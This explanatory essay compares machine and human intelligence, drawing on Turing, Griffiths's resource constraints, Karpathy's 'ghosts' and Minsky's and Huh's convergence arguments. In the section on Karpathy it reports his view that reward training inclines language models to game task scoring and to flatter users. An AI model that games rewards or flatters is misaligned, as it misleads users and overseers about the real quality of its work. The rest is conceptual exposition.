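# Machine intelligence unlike human intelligence

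## What it means for a machine to be intelligent in a different way

Researchers in artificial intelligence, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind study whether a machine could reason, learn and solve problems well in ways that humans do not, and what such a machine would do better or worse than people. The question dates from the first years of digital computing, but it has become more practical now that computer programs write essays and software.

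In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too vague and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. Turing raised the objection that machines might do something "which ought to be described as thinking" but which differs greatly from what people do. He compared this to a man trying to pass for a machine, who would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, though nobody would infer that he cannot think. Turing called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does turn out to play the game well. His reply does not address a machine that loses, which might be unintelligent or might be intelligent in some way that typed conversation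 does not bring out.

The philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed a research programme on the range of possible minds in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman argued against a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Adults differ from infants, chimpanzees and mice, and machines differ from all of these and from one another, so the space of possible minds "is not a continuum, nor is it a dichotomy". He proposed to describe each sort of mind by what it can and cannot do, including internal abilities such as recognising a face, and then to explain which mechanisms give it those abilities. Sloman told Ball that researchers had largely ignored the paper, though Ball found several leading AI researchers who credit it as a catalyst. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from Sloman's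 paper, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many possible minds. That conclusion depends heavily on treating minds as software, and counting programs doesn't show how many of them would be good at anything.

### Intelligence, human level and consciousness

Calling an unfamiliar mind intelligent requires a definition of intelligence that does not mention people. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. A chess program achieves one kind of goal in one kind of environment. People achieve far more, but they cannot detect electric fields in water, and nearly all their plans fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. On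 this account, generality comes in degrees and along many dimensions, and whether those dimensions can fairly be reduced to one score is disputed.

Human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by comparison with people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a typical definition from the AI company Google DeepMind, which requires AI to be at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the well-educated adult as the standard and score machines on adapted psychological tests, with 100% signifying AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the human standard as needlessly narrow, on the grounds that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes an even stricter definition, under which an AGI must behave indistinguishably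 from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks.

The strict definition of human-level AGI requires a machine to perform the same as people, so it would exclude one that was far better at arithmetic. DeepMind's looser definition is more useful for comparing minds because it only requires a machine to at least match people across most cognitive tasks, however much it differs from them in other ways.

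None of this settles whether an intelligent machine would be conscious. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, a talk on the website Edge, leaned towards the view that general intelligence does not require consciousness. He thought the claim needed fleshing out, because consciousness has several aspects that occur together in people but might occur separately in a machine. Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, plotted possible minds on two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness, and noted that complexity of behaviour would need a third. Chatbots are hard to place on this diagram because they come very close to people in their command of language, yet he finds them more exotic in other respects than a bee, an octopus or a cat, all of which have bodies and share an ancestry with humans. Shanahan says that the diagram serves a rhetorical purpose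 and would not survive close philosophical scrutiny. It still separates human-likeness from capacity for consciousness, which people conflate, and one can study what a machine does well, and how, without knowing where it falls on the consciousness axis.

### Representational limits and resource constraints

A representational limit is a bound on the distinctions, structures or quantities that a system can encode, hold or manipulate. A resource constraint is a bound on the data, time, computation or communication available to it. Discussions of AI often focus on what machines cannot represent, so the first example here is a representational limit that humans have and the machine does not.

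People with ordinary colour vision have three types of cone, which are light-sensitive cells in the retina. Each type responds to a broad band of wavelengths, more strongly to some than to others. A cone's signal depends on how much light it absorbs and doesn't indicate which wavelengths that light contained. If S(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ and c(λ) is the sensitivity of one cone type, the response of that type is the sum of S(λ) × c(λ) over all wavelengths. The three cone types therefore reduce the spectrum to three sums, and the rest of the information in it is lost.

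If an instrument samples a light at 31 wavelengths, it describes the light with 31 numbers. The eye passes on only three weighted totals of those numbers, so the list can change in 28 independent directions while all three totals stay the same. Physically different lights can therefore look identical. *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?* (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of light at 580 nanometres, which looks yellow, and a balanced mixture of 560 and 620 nanometres, which looks exactly the same. A spectrometer, which measures each wavelength separately, shows one peak for the pure light and two for the mixture. A person can't tell the two apart however long they look, because the difference is lost at the cones and later processing can't restore it.

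The limit is real, but it does less harm in daily life than one might expect. Morimoto and colleagues simulated 20,132 real surfaces, including flowers, fruit, leaves, skin and manufactured objects, under ten measured lighting environments. Of roughly 203 million pairs of surfaces, about 12,700 were indistinguishable at some angle to an observer with three cone types. For observers with two cone types, there were between 173,000 and 266,000 such pairs, about fourteen to twenty-one times as many. Sunlight and skylight have different spectra, so tilting a surface changes the mix of light that falls on it. For observers with three cone types, tilting separated 88.5% of the matching pairs outdoors and 81.5% indoors. This was a simulation, and whether people really use such differences remains to be tested. *Color constancy in real-world settings* supports the same conclusion, however. Across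 the objects in that study, the theoretical size of the ambiguity had no significant correlation with how stable their colours looked to people.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, argues that much of what is distinctive in human thought comes from three resource constraints that every human being faces: limited time, limited computation and limited communication between brains. A rough way to distinguish a resource constraint from a limit on what the senses can detect is to ask whether more of the resource would help. Another hour lets a person finish a long sum, but it doesn't help them tell apart two yellow lights that look identical, unless they also use it to look again under another lamp. The extra data then gets around the limit without removing it.

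Any claim that a mind or machine cannot represent something has to specify whether it has tools available. Few people can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, because they cannot hold that many digits at once. Pencil and paper remove this representational limit, so that the task requires only time and patience. Tools may also loosen the limit that cones place on human color vision. *Design considerations for the enhancement of human color vision* describes a pair of filters, one for each eye, meant to raise the effective number of cone types, provided that the brain can adapt to the extra signals.

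### Unlike in performance, unlike in method

A machine can differ from people in what it does or how it does it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that require intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Turing's game tests only for outward familiarity, and only in typed conversation.

Different methods of multiplying can produce the same answer, and the answer alone doesn't show which method was used. To multiply 47 by 86, a person with a pencil works out 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then adds the two to get 4,042. A pocket calculator that uses binary arithmetic can treat 86 as 64 + 16 + 4 + 2. It doubles 47 repeatedly to get the matching products, 3,008, 752, 188 and 94, which also add up to 4,042. Another device might store a table of every product up to 100 × 100 and look the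 answer up.

Speed and mistakes are better clues than correct answers to whether a person or a machine did a calculation. People forget to carry a digit or misremember seven times eight, while a calculator is more likely to run out of room on its display. A sample answer in Turing's paper comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and both the delay and the error would help a machine pass for a person.

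A machine can also use the same method as a human and perform differently. Turing explained digital computers by comparing them to a human computer, a clerk who follows fixed rules from a book and works on paper. A machine that carries out the clerk's rules one by one uses the same method, at least in outline, but is much faster.

Comparing the performance of machines and people takes more than one number. A capability profile is the pattern of a system's performance across many kinds of task. An uneven or "jagged" profile combines performance far above the human level on some tasks with failures on tasks that people find easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that tests built around the well-educated adult gave the systems of 2024 and 2025 such a profile, with high marks for knowledge and severe deficits in long-term memory storage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel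 use the term "strange intelligence" for intelligence with an unfamiliar pattern of abilities and errors. Strangeness in their sense is relative to the observer. Dogs are more familiar to people than octopuses are, and a hunter-gatherer and a professor would find different things familiar.

### What goes on inside a language model

Most current AI systems, unlike a calculator, have no manual that describes their method. A neural network is a program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Every connection between units has a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds the results, applies a simple function and sends the outcome onward. Instead of choosing the weights by hand, engineers run the network on a great many examples while a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to reduce errors. These adjustments produce the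 network's method. Turing foresaw something like this and wanted his definition of a machine to include devices that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built around models of this kind. Shanahan points out that one could pause this process for a year between two tokens and get the same reply, whereas a cook with a pan on the boil cannot pause her brain and resume later. He also warns against reading too much into this, since each step takes in the conversation so far. Still, it is a large difference in inner workings, and it doesn't show in the text the model produces.

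A language model converts incoming text into internal representations, from which it computes the outgoing probabilities. A representation is the internal state by which a system encodes an input, and in a neural network it is usually a vector, or list of numbers. The three cone signals are a small example. They encode a light as a list of three numbers, and the rest of the visual system can't distinguish two lights that have the same list. A language model uses lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and their positions relative to one another matter most. For example, the vector for "violin" may be close to the one for "cello" and far from the one for "gravel".

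Researchers can use such relations to compare systems that have no parts in common. They give the same inputs to two networks, or to a network and a person in a brain scanner, and check whether inputs that lie close together in one also lie close together in the other. Representational similarity measures how well the two arrangements match. It gives partial evidence about whether the systems work alike internally, since two systems might arrange words in the same way and then use them quite differently.

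### Surpass, mirror, converge

Three expectations about AI recur in the debate. The first is that machines may surpass people in nearly everything, which researchers can check by comparing scores. The second is that machines may mirror people, reproducing both their abilities and their methods. Checking this requires comparing machines' ability profiles and methods with those of people. The third is that capable systems may converge, arriving independently at the same representations of the world. Researchers can check this by comparing the internal representations of different systems.

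A system can outperform people without solving problems the way they do. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Careful analysis and a great deal of computing have produced a gigantic lookup table of the shortest solution from every scrambled position, none longer than 20 moves. The fastest human solvers use methods that take around 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred standard sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Their whole method fits in a short booklet. The lookup table contains nothing like these intermediate goals.

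A system can also mirror people without surpassing them. An example would be a program that copied a typical ten-year-old's long multiplication, including the forgotten carries. Systems can also converge with each other without mirroring people. Two spectrometers from rival makers will both detect a difference between the two yellow lights that look the same to the human eye.

Mirroring, surpassing and convergence are not fully independent. A machine that reproduced the human profile exactly, including its weaknesses, could not also surpass people, which is why Schneider remarks that today's chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" in some respects to meet the strict standard for AGI. A machine can, however, use human methods and still surpass people, as Turing's mechanical clerk shows. Convergence is harder to separate from mirroring because language models learn from text that people wrote.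 A resemblance between a model and a person, or between two models, may come from that text rather than show that they developed it independently. If people count among the capable systems that converge, then converging machines would also mirror people internally to some extent, though they could still differ in speed, memory and the tasks at which they fail.

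## The view that different limits produce different kinds of mind

A person with a booklet and a computer with a lookup table can both solve a Rubik's cube, and Griffiths thinks their different methods are typical of human and machine intelligence. He borrows a way of explaining minds from the vision scientist David Marr and the psychologists Roger Shepard and John Anderson. They took one ability, such as generalising from examples, worked out what problem it solves and what the ideal solution would be, and used that solution to explain what people do. Griffiths asks what all the problems people face have in common, and answers that people must solve them with limited time, computation and communication.

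These constraints make one another worse. A brain's fixed capacity is a greater handicap when time is short, and people who can't transfer a problem directly to others can't easily use others' brains to help solve it. All vertebrates, not only people, share these constraints. Many machines are free of them, and Griffiths expects such machines to be intelligent without the traits that the constraints produce in people.

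### Short lives and learning from few examples

A million hours is about 114 years, and a person has to learn everything they know in much less time than that. They have to learn some things very quickly. Griffiths points out that people who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived.

Lifespan also affects when to stop gathering information. An unfamiliar restaurant may serve a bad dinner, but a diner who likes it can keep going back, so trying it makes more sense for someone who has just moved to town than for someone who leaves tomorrow. The same trade-off may explain why people explore so much in childhood and rely more on what they already know as they age.

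To learn from little data, a learner needs a strong inductive bias, something other than the data that pushes it towards the right conclusion. Bayes's rule makes this exact. After a learner sees data d, the probability of a hypothesis h is proportional to p(d | h) × p(h), where p(d | h) measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data and p(h), the prior, is how plausible the learner found it beforehand. Suppose each encounter with a tiger doubles the odds that tigers are dangerous. A learner who starts at 1,000 to 1 against needs ten encounters to reach even odds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while one who starts at 4 to 1 against needs two. A strong prior helps only if it favours the right hypothesis, and a learner who starts out confident that tigers are friendly needs more encounters to learn that they are dangerous than one who starts with no opinion.

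Machines can learn from far more data than any person can. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, put the training data of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, at about 15 trillion tokens. If a token counts as one word, a person talking at 150 words a minute would need about 190,000 years to say that much without a pause. Griffiths gave the physicist Sean Carroll a lower estimate for large language models, equivalent to 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous speech, whereas a child learns to use language in about five years. Even at the lowest figure, the model gets a thousand times as much language as the child. The comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because a child also sees and handles the things that people talk about and can use words to get what it wants.

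Griffiths told Carroll that inductive bias makes up the gap. Some of that bias presumably comes from evolution, and a technique called metalearning shows how a slow process could prepare a fast one. In a version called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a neural network begins every task t with the same weights θ and takes one step that reduces its error on that task:

φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here Lₜ is the error on the task, ∇Lₜ(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest, α sets the size of the step and φₜ is the resulting set of weights. An outer loop then searches for the θ that minimizes the total error after the step, which is the sum of Lₜ(φₜ) over all tasks. The starting weights can perform poorly on the tasks, as long as training on a little data makes them perform well. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner step to learning within a lifetime. He adds that tuning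 the starting point is only worthwhile if data in the inner loop is scarce.

Data is less scarce for most AI systems than for people. A company can often buy or collect more, and Griffiths notes that this tends to work better than trying to engineer a good bias. A machine may therefore do without the biases that let people learn from a few examples, but it would then need a vast number of examples.

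### One brain and the use of subgoals

People can't add brain capacity when a problem is too big for them, so they divide the problem. Suppose a task takes twelve steps with ten options at each step. A planner who considers every sequence must check 10¹², or a trillion. If the planner fixes intermediate goals after the fourth and eighth steps, there are three stretches of 10⁴ sequences each, or 30,000 in all. This makes the search about 33 million times smaller, but the best route may not pass through either goal, so the resulting plan is probably somewhat worse. People can also reuse a solution to one stretch when a similar stretch appears in another problem.

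Early AI researchers took subgoals from studies of human problem-solving and built them into their programs. Griffiths argues that subgoals aren't a necessary part of intelligence. With enough computation, a system can plan all the way to the final goal. This may be why experts in the board game Go found some of recent programs' moves alien. A program may choose a move for a small expected advantage many steps later, with no intermediate aim that an onlooker could identify.

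Rational metareasoning is the theory of how much to think, and about what. Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(x) | a], where u(x) is how good outcome x would be and E is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theory charges nothing for the work of calculating that average. In rational metareasoning the agent chooses a computation c, and the quantity to maximise is

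maxₐ E_c[u(x) | a] − cost(c)

E_c is the expected utility as estimated by the computation, and maxₐ means that the agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. The last term is what the agent gives up to run the computation, such as time or energy. An agent should choose the computation whose value exceeds this loss by the most.

The Rubik's cube shows the effect of the cost term. Let utility be minus the number of seconds spent turning the cube, let cost be the number of seconds spent thinking, and suppose that a solver makes five turns a second. The 20 moves of the longest stored solution then take four seconds, and the 50 or so moves of the human methods take ten. The shortest path therefore saves a person about six seconds of turning, which is worthwhile only if finding it takes less extra thought than that. A cube has about 43 quintillion positions. A person who examined one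 a second would need more than a trillion years to go through them all, and no one could memorise the table. For a computer with the answers in storage, the cost is close to zero and the shortest path is better, so the person and the computer use different methods even though each uses the best one available to them.

Limited computation also produces errors that look irrational until one considers how much computation it would take to avoid them. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk on the Edge website, considers people who judge a risk by imagining a few possible outcomes. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, a person who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would imagine a harmless one five times in six. It would take 38 imagined outcomes to bring the chance of never having thought of the bullet below one in a thousand. (Griffiths gives about 51, which is closer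 to the number for one in ten thousand.) It is quicker to imagine each outcome with a probability proportional to its true probability multiplied by the size of its utility, good or bad. That makes disasters come to mind too often, but it makes judgments from small samples much less erratic. People who think too much about sharks before they go snorkelling may be using a good strategy for a brain that can imagine only a few outcomes.

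A machine that can draw thousands of samples does not need this bias. In the talk, Griffiths makes a similar point about the 1997 chess match between the world champion Garry Kasparov and the IBM computer Deep Blue. Kasparov used about as much energy as a light bulb and considered perhaps three moves a second. Griffiths says Deep Blue considered about 100,000 a second, well below the 200 million positions a second usually given. Deep Blue won, but Kasparov came close with a tiny fraction of the search, so he must have been choosing very well which moves to think about. A machine that can search every move within reach has less need to develop that skill.

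### Slow speech and the need for culture

In the talk *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence estimates how fast people can share what they know. A bit is the information in the result of one coin toss. Lawrence assumes that an English word carries 12 bits on average, a figure he credits to Claude Shannon. A typical speaker at a TEDx event says about 160 words a minute, or about 32 bits a second. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, cites an estimate of 35 to 40 bits a second across spoken languages, with people speaking more slowly in languages that carry more information per syllable. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) uses a maximum of 60 bits a second for talking or reading.

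These estimates differ by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the gap between people and machines. Lawrence (July 2026) gave 2,000 bits a minute for people and 600 billion for machines, a ratio of 300 million to one.

Lawrence then defines a system's embodiment factor as its computing power divided by its communication bandwidth. He takes a desktop computer to perform about 10¹⁰ operations a second and send about 10⁹ bits a second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person he uses 10¹⁸ operations and 100 bits a second, which gives 10¹⁶. At those rates, a person would need about 300 million years to report everything the brain computes in one second, although the text of the talk gives 15 billion years and a table in it gives 5 billion.

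The human embodiment factor is much less certain than the speech rates. The figure of 10¹⁸ operations is an estimate of what it would take to simulate a brain, which Lawrence uses because nobody knows how to measure a brain's computing power directly. The factor also includes a great deal of activity, such as the control of muscles, that people wouldn't want to communicate. However, the case for a communication constraint doesn't depend on the factor, because the speech rate alone shows that people can pass on very little of what they know.

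Lawrence argues that people make up for this by keeping detailed models of one another. He retells a scene that the playwright Beau Willimon described to him. A man comes home to find his partner silent on the sofa. He knows her mother was seriously ill, so he goes to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears because she realises he understands what has happened. The sound of a kettle carries almost no information by itself, and nearly all of the message comes from what they already know about each other.

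Griffiths derives language, teaching and culture from the same constraint. People can't copy skills between brains, so pupils have to learn from examples, and a teacher who picks the most useful ones saves them time. Writing preserves knowledge after the person who acquired it dies, and division of labour lets each person learn about fewer things from more data.

A population can carry out a calculation that none of its members could. Griffiths compares cultural evolution to a particle filter, an algorithm that approximates Bayes's rule using many hypotheses. Suppose that 50 people believe one theory, 50 believe another, and new evidence is four times as likely under the first. If members of the next generation choose teachers in proportion to how well the teachers' theories predicted that evidence, about 80% will learn the first theory and 20% the second. Bayes's rule gives the same probabilities,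 although each person believes only one theory and nobody has calculated the probabilities. The model optimistically assumes that people choose teachers by their success at prediction.

An engineer can copy what one machine has learned directly into another, so Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger need not be bad for a machine that has already passed on its data. He thinks AI systems need language and teaching only if they have to work as separate agents that can't read one another's states. He expects systems without that restriction to lack those aspects of human intelligence.

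### Karpathy's ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in *The space of minds* by comparing the processes that shaped animals and language models. He describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences. Natural selection gave animals a drive to preserve themselves, fear and disgust as built-in survival rules, and a lot of brainpower for dealing with friends and rivals. Language models begin by imitating human text. Companies then train them on tasks that earn rewards and select the versions that users like, which he thinks makes the models inclined to guess what a task's scoring rewards and to flatter. Animals also need to be competent at many things because failing at any of them can mean death, while a language model can fail at an odd task and carry on as before.

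Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are made of different stuff from brains and learn by a different algorithm. Karpathy thinks the difference in pressure matters more, because it determines what each kind of mind becomes as it improves.

In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) illustrates the difference with a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth. That is too little time to learn to run from scratch, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. AI developers can't rerun evolution, so they use a huge collection of internet documents as a substitute, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He describes the result as a ghost rather than an animal, a statistical distillation of what people have written. He suggests that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds.

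Karpathy himself says, though, that these ghosts are "muddled by humanity". People wrote the text that the models imitate, and engineers chose the tasks for later training. The largest part of the training is imitation, so it pulls a language model towards human behaviour even though natural selection has no part in it. Karpathy's argument gives a good reason to expect some difference between the ghosts and animals, but it leaves open how large the difference will be and whether it will last. Further training might make the ghosts more like animals, or they might drift away and remain permanently different.

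### Machines have limits of their own

Computers have limited resources too. Chips and electricity cost money, and a self-driving car has to brake before it has considered every possibility. Griffiths acknowledged this in his 2019 talk, saying that every realistic agent, human or computer, has limited computation and should be judged by how well it uses it.

Speed alone also helps less than one might expect. In the planning example, with ten options at each step, a machine that searches a million times as fast as a person can look only six steps further ahead in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the search by ten. On a long enough problem the machine will still need subgoals, though it may place them much further apart than people do, or in places where no person would.

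The constraint on communication is much easier for machines to escape. Copying a trained network takes far less computation than training it again, and even a larger network can be copied without anything like a human education. The constraint on data lies somewhere in between. Money can buy more data in many fields, but Karpathy notes that the supply of human text is finite, and Griffiths mentions particle physics and cosmology as sciences where data is very limited. He also gives the example of software that has to adapt to a new user, who may give up on it if it learns too slowly.

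Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most when they face all three constraints together, as an autonomous space probe does. The probe has to ration its power, decide for itself what to do and send its findings home over a slow link with long delays. A language model in a data centre is in a very different position. If Griffiths is right, how closely a machine resembles people should depend on its task and the resources available to it.

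### Other routes to the same traits

The argument so far explains certain human traits as ways of living with constraints. A system without a constraint could still have the corresponding trait, since it might acquire it in some other way. Griffiths writes only that we "might expect" machines without the constraints not to have the traits.

Language models already learn some things from a few examples without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model shown several words and their translations into an invented code can often continue the pattern. Karpathy told Patel that training on internet text gives a model a store of knowledge and also builds small internal algorithms, including those for in-context learning. He compared the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and the current conversation to working memory. Patel calculated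 that the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training data, but holds about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in the conversation, some 35 million times as much. These figures fit Karpathy's comparison, though storage isn't the same as learning.

This is less damaging to Griffiths's account than it looks. A training document is short, so to predict its later words well, the network has to learn quickly what is peculiar to that document. Data is scarce within each document even though the whole collection is immense, much as in metalearning. Scarcity may still produce quick learning, but a machine can encounter scarce data in training without having a short life.

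A machine can also acquire humanlike traits by imitation. In *Mind and Machine Intelligence*, Lawrence said that a computer could not understand the depth of the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", because it has no model of the human lives behind it. Current chatbots readily explain why the story is sad. Whether they understand it as people do is a separate question, but they have acquired at least the outward ability without being limited to communicating at 40 bits a second. The people who wrote their training text did have that limit, and it shaped what they wrote. The text also contains plans with subgoals and lessons for beginners, so a language model can pick up human habits of dividing up problems and teaching, whether or not it needs them.

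There is also evidence of a constraint failing to produce the expected trait. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes experiments in which artificial agents have to develop a shared language over a channel of limited bandwidth. Their languages typically lack compositionality, the property that lets someone work out the meaning of "red square" from the meanings of "red" and "square". Griffiths cites the suggestion that human language became compositional because each generation has only limited time to pass it on. The experiments don't refute this suggestion, because a narrow channel between two agents doesn't reproduce the passing of language from one generation to the next. But they do show that limited communication isn't enough by itself to produce compositionality, and that any explanation of the trait by such limits also depends on who has to learn from whom, and how fast.

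Griffiths suggests that machines with human-looking traits may have acquired them differently from people. He told Carroll that a language model and a five-year-old might both use language well, even though the model had learned to do so in a way that would seem very strange to people. He cited some errors of language models as signs of this. If so, the constraints would explain how people do things better than they explain which things only people can do.

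### From different to worse at something

Griffiths concluded in a Guardian essay on 3 May 2026 that AI will be better than people in some ways and worse in others. It is already better at arithmetic and the cube, but that it will be worse in other ways doesn't follow from the claim that machines have different limits and therefore different minds.

The cube is a counterexample to that inference. The lookup table works nothing like a human solver, yet it is at least as good on every scrambled cube. In principle, a machine could use brute force or imitation across many tasks to match whatever people achieve by using limited resources efficiently. To show that machines will be worse at something, one must also show that some human strength depends on human limits, or that a machine must give up that strength to gain another.

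Some apparent weaknesses of machines show up only when machines are held to human limits. A language model trained on no more words than a five-year-old has heard would probably speak much worse than the child, but nobody has to restrict it in that way. Being bad at learning from little data matters only when more data doesn't exist or the system has to act before it arrives, as with new diseases, unfamiliar users and experiments that nobody can repeat. In those cases, the biases that help people learn from little data could give them an advantage, unless the machine has picked up equally good ones from its training.

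Griffiths's conversation with Carroll contains the start of an argument that human-like biases involve a trade-off. Carroll asked whether giving a network such biases might make it less creative, since programs that taught themselves Go and chess did better than those that started from human games. Griffiths replied that it would make the network less inclined to find solutions unlike the human ones, which he called "a plus and a minus". A bias that speeds up learning on one set of problems slows it down on others, as with the learner who expected tigers to be friendly. This trade-off applies to a learner with a single set of biases, but a machine could hold several sets and choose among them according to the task. Rational metareasoning is a theory of how to make that choice. The trade-off would then put machines at a lasting disadvantage only if choosing, or keeping so many methods ready,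 required more resources than they had.

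## The view that capable minds come to resemble one another

Griffiths argues that minds under different constraints will work differently. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, also explained minds by their constraints but came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he wrote that he thought people could converse with beings from another planet, provided both sides wanted to, because limits on space, time and materials would lead both to think in similar ways. A data centre has more of all three than a brain does, but its supply of each is still limited.

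### Ideas that any search would find

Minsky's first argument is about economy. A scene with 50 features contains about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations of them. An animal that remembered each combination separately would never see the same thing twice, so it could learn nothing from experience. Dividing the scene into objects avoids this, because the features of a dog tend to occur together and dogs turn up in other scenes. It also lets a small brain apply the same machinery to one object after another. Minsky expected intelligent aliens to have symbols for objects, causes and goals, and to use memory, planning and subgoals.

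Griffiths thinks a machine with enough computation could do without subgoals. Minsky admitted he could not prove that every problem solver must use them, and said only that nobody had found a comparably powerful idea. The earlier planning example supports Minsky on long problems, but it doesn't show that a machine would choose the same subgoals as a person.

His second argument, which he called sparseness, is that very simple ideas have no near neighbours. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow tested this on Turing machines, minimal computers that follow a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols. They worked through the first few thousand possible rule tables. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

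Minsky's explanation is that few short sets of rules exist, and each has an enormous number of consequences, so there aren't enough of them to produce every slight variation on arithmetic. If a number system treated 139 and 145 as the same number, subtracting 139 from each would make 6 equal to 0. Then 4 + 5 would equal 3, and a herder with seven sheep would have as many as a herder with one. Anyone who needs to keep track of real things will end up with ordinary arithmetic or something far more complicated.

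Minsky called his own arguments very weak, and they are most convincing for arithmetic. He expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated ideas can have many variations. He also warned that people are poor judges of which ideas are simple, since standing on two feet feels easy but depends on very complex machinery in the brain. The experiment is also limited because it started with the smallest rule tables, while neither evolution nor the training of a neural network works through a list of short programs in order.

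Even where sparseness holds, minds that share an idea may use it differently. For example, multiplication can be done by one method with a pencil and by another in a calculator. Sparseness gives a reason to expect aliens and machines to have the same arithmetic, but much less reason to expect them to do sums as people do.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

More recently, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training goals, data and kinds of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and text are the shadows here, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will recover the same structure behind them.

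The claim is about relations between vectors and not about the numbers in them. A network f turns an input x into a vector f(x), and Huh and colleagues measure the similarity of two inputs by the inner product

K(x₁, x₂) = ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Suppose one network encodes "violin" as (1, 0) and "cello" as (0.8, 0.6), while another encodes them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The lists look different, but the inner product is 0.8 in both cases. If this held for every pair of inputs, the two networks would have the same representation in the sense that matters here.

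Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- **More tasks leave fewer options.** Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few of them. A network that only sorts fruit by ripeness could ignore size, but one that also packs the fruit into boxes could not.
- **Larger models can reach more solutions.** If there is a best representation for the usual training goals, a large model is more likely than a small one to be able to express it. Two small models may each settle for a different second best.
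- **Training favours simple solutions.** A large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but networks tend towards simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

The second reason depends on the third. Extra capacity gives a model access to more odd solutions as well as to the best one, so larger models might become less alike without a preference for simplicity. The first reason is also incomplete. Fewer representations are adequate as tasks accumulate, but the few that remain need not be similar.

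Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised world of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description. They consider networks that learn to tell whether two observations came from around the same time or from unrelated times. If two events occur close together five times as often as chance would produce, training pushes the inner product of the vectors the network assigns to them towards log 5, plus a constant. Swapping every picture for its description doesn't change how often events occur together, so a network trained on the descriptions ends up with the same value.

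The proof assumes that every kind of observation carries all the information about an event, which isn't true in the real world. Huh and colleagues ask whether language could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore suggest a weaker version, in which the information shared by two inputs and the capacity of each model limit how closely the representations can agree. For example, a network that received only the three cone signals couldn't distinguish the two yellow lights that look identical to people, so it could never match a network that received the whole spectrum, however large both became. Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts.

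Watching the world may not be enough to learn how it works. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, objects that different causal structures can produce exactly the same observations. For example, a barometer falls before a storm. A system that has only seen the two together can use one to predict the other, but it can't tell from those observations alone whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm. Networks trained on the same observations could agree and still be unable to answer that question. Thomas suggests that training through experiments might change what networks converge on, if they converge at all.

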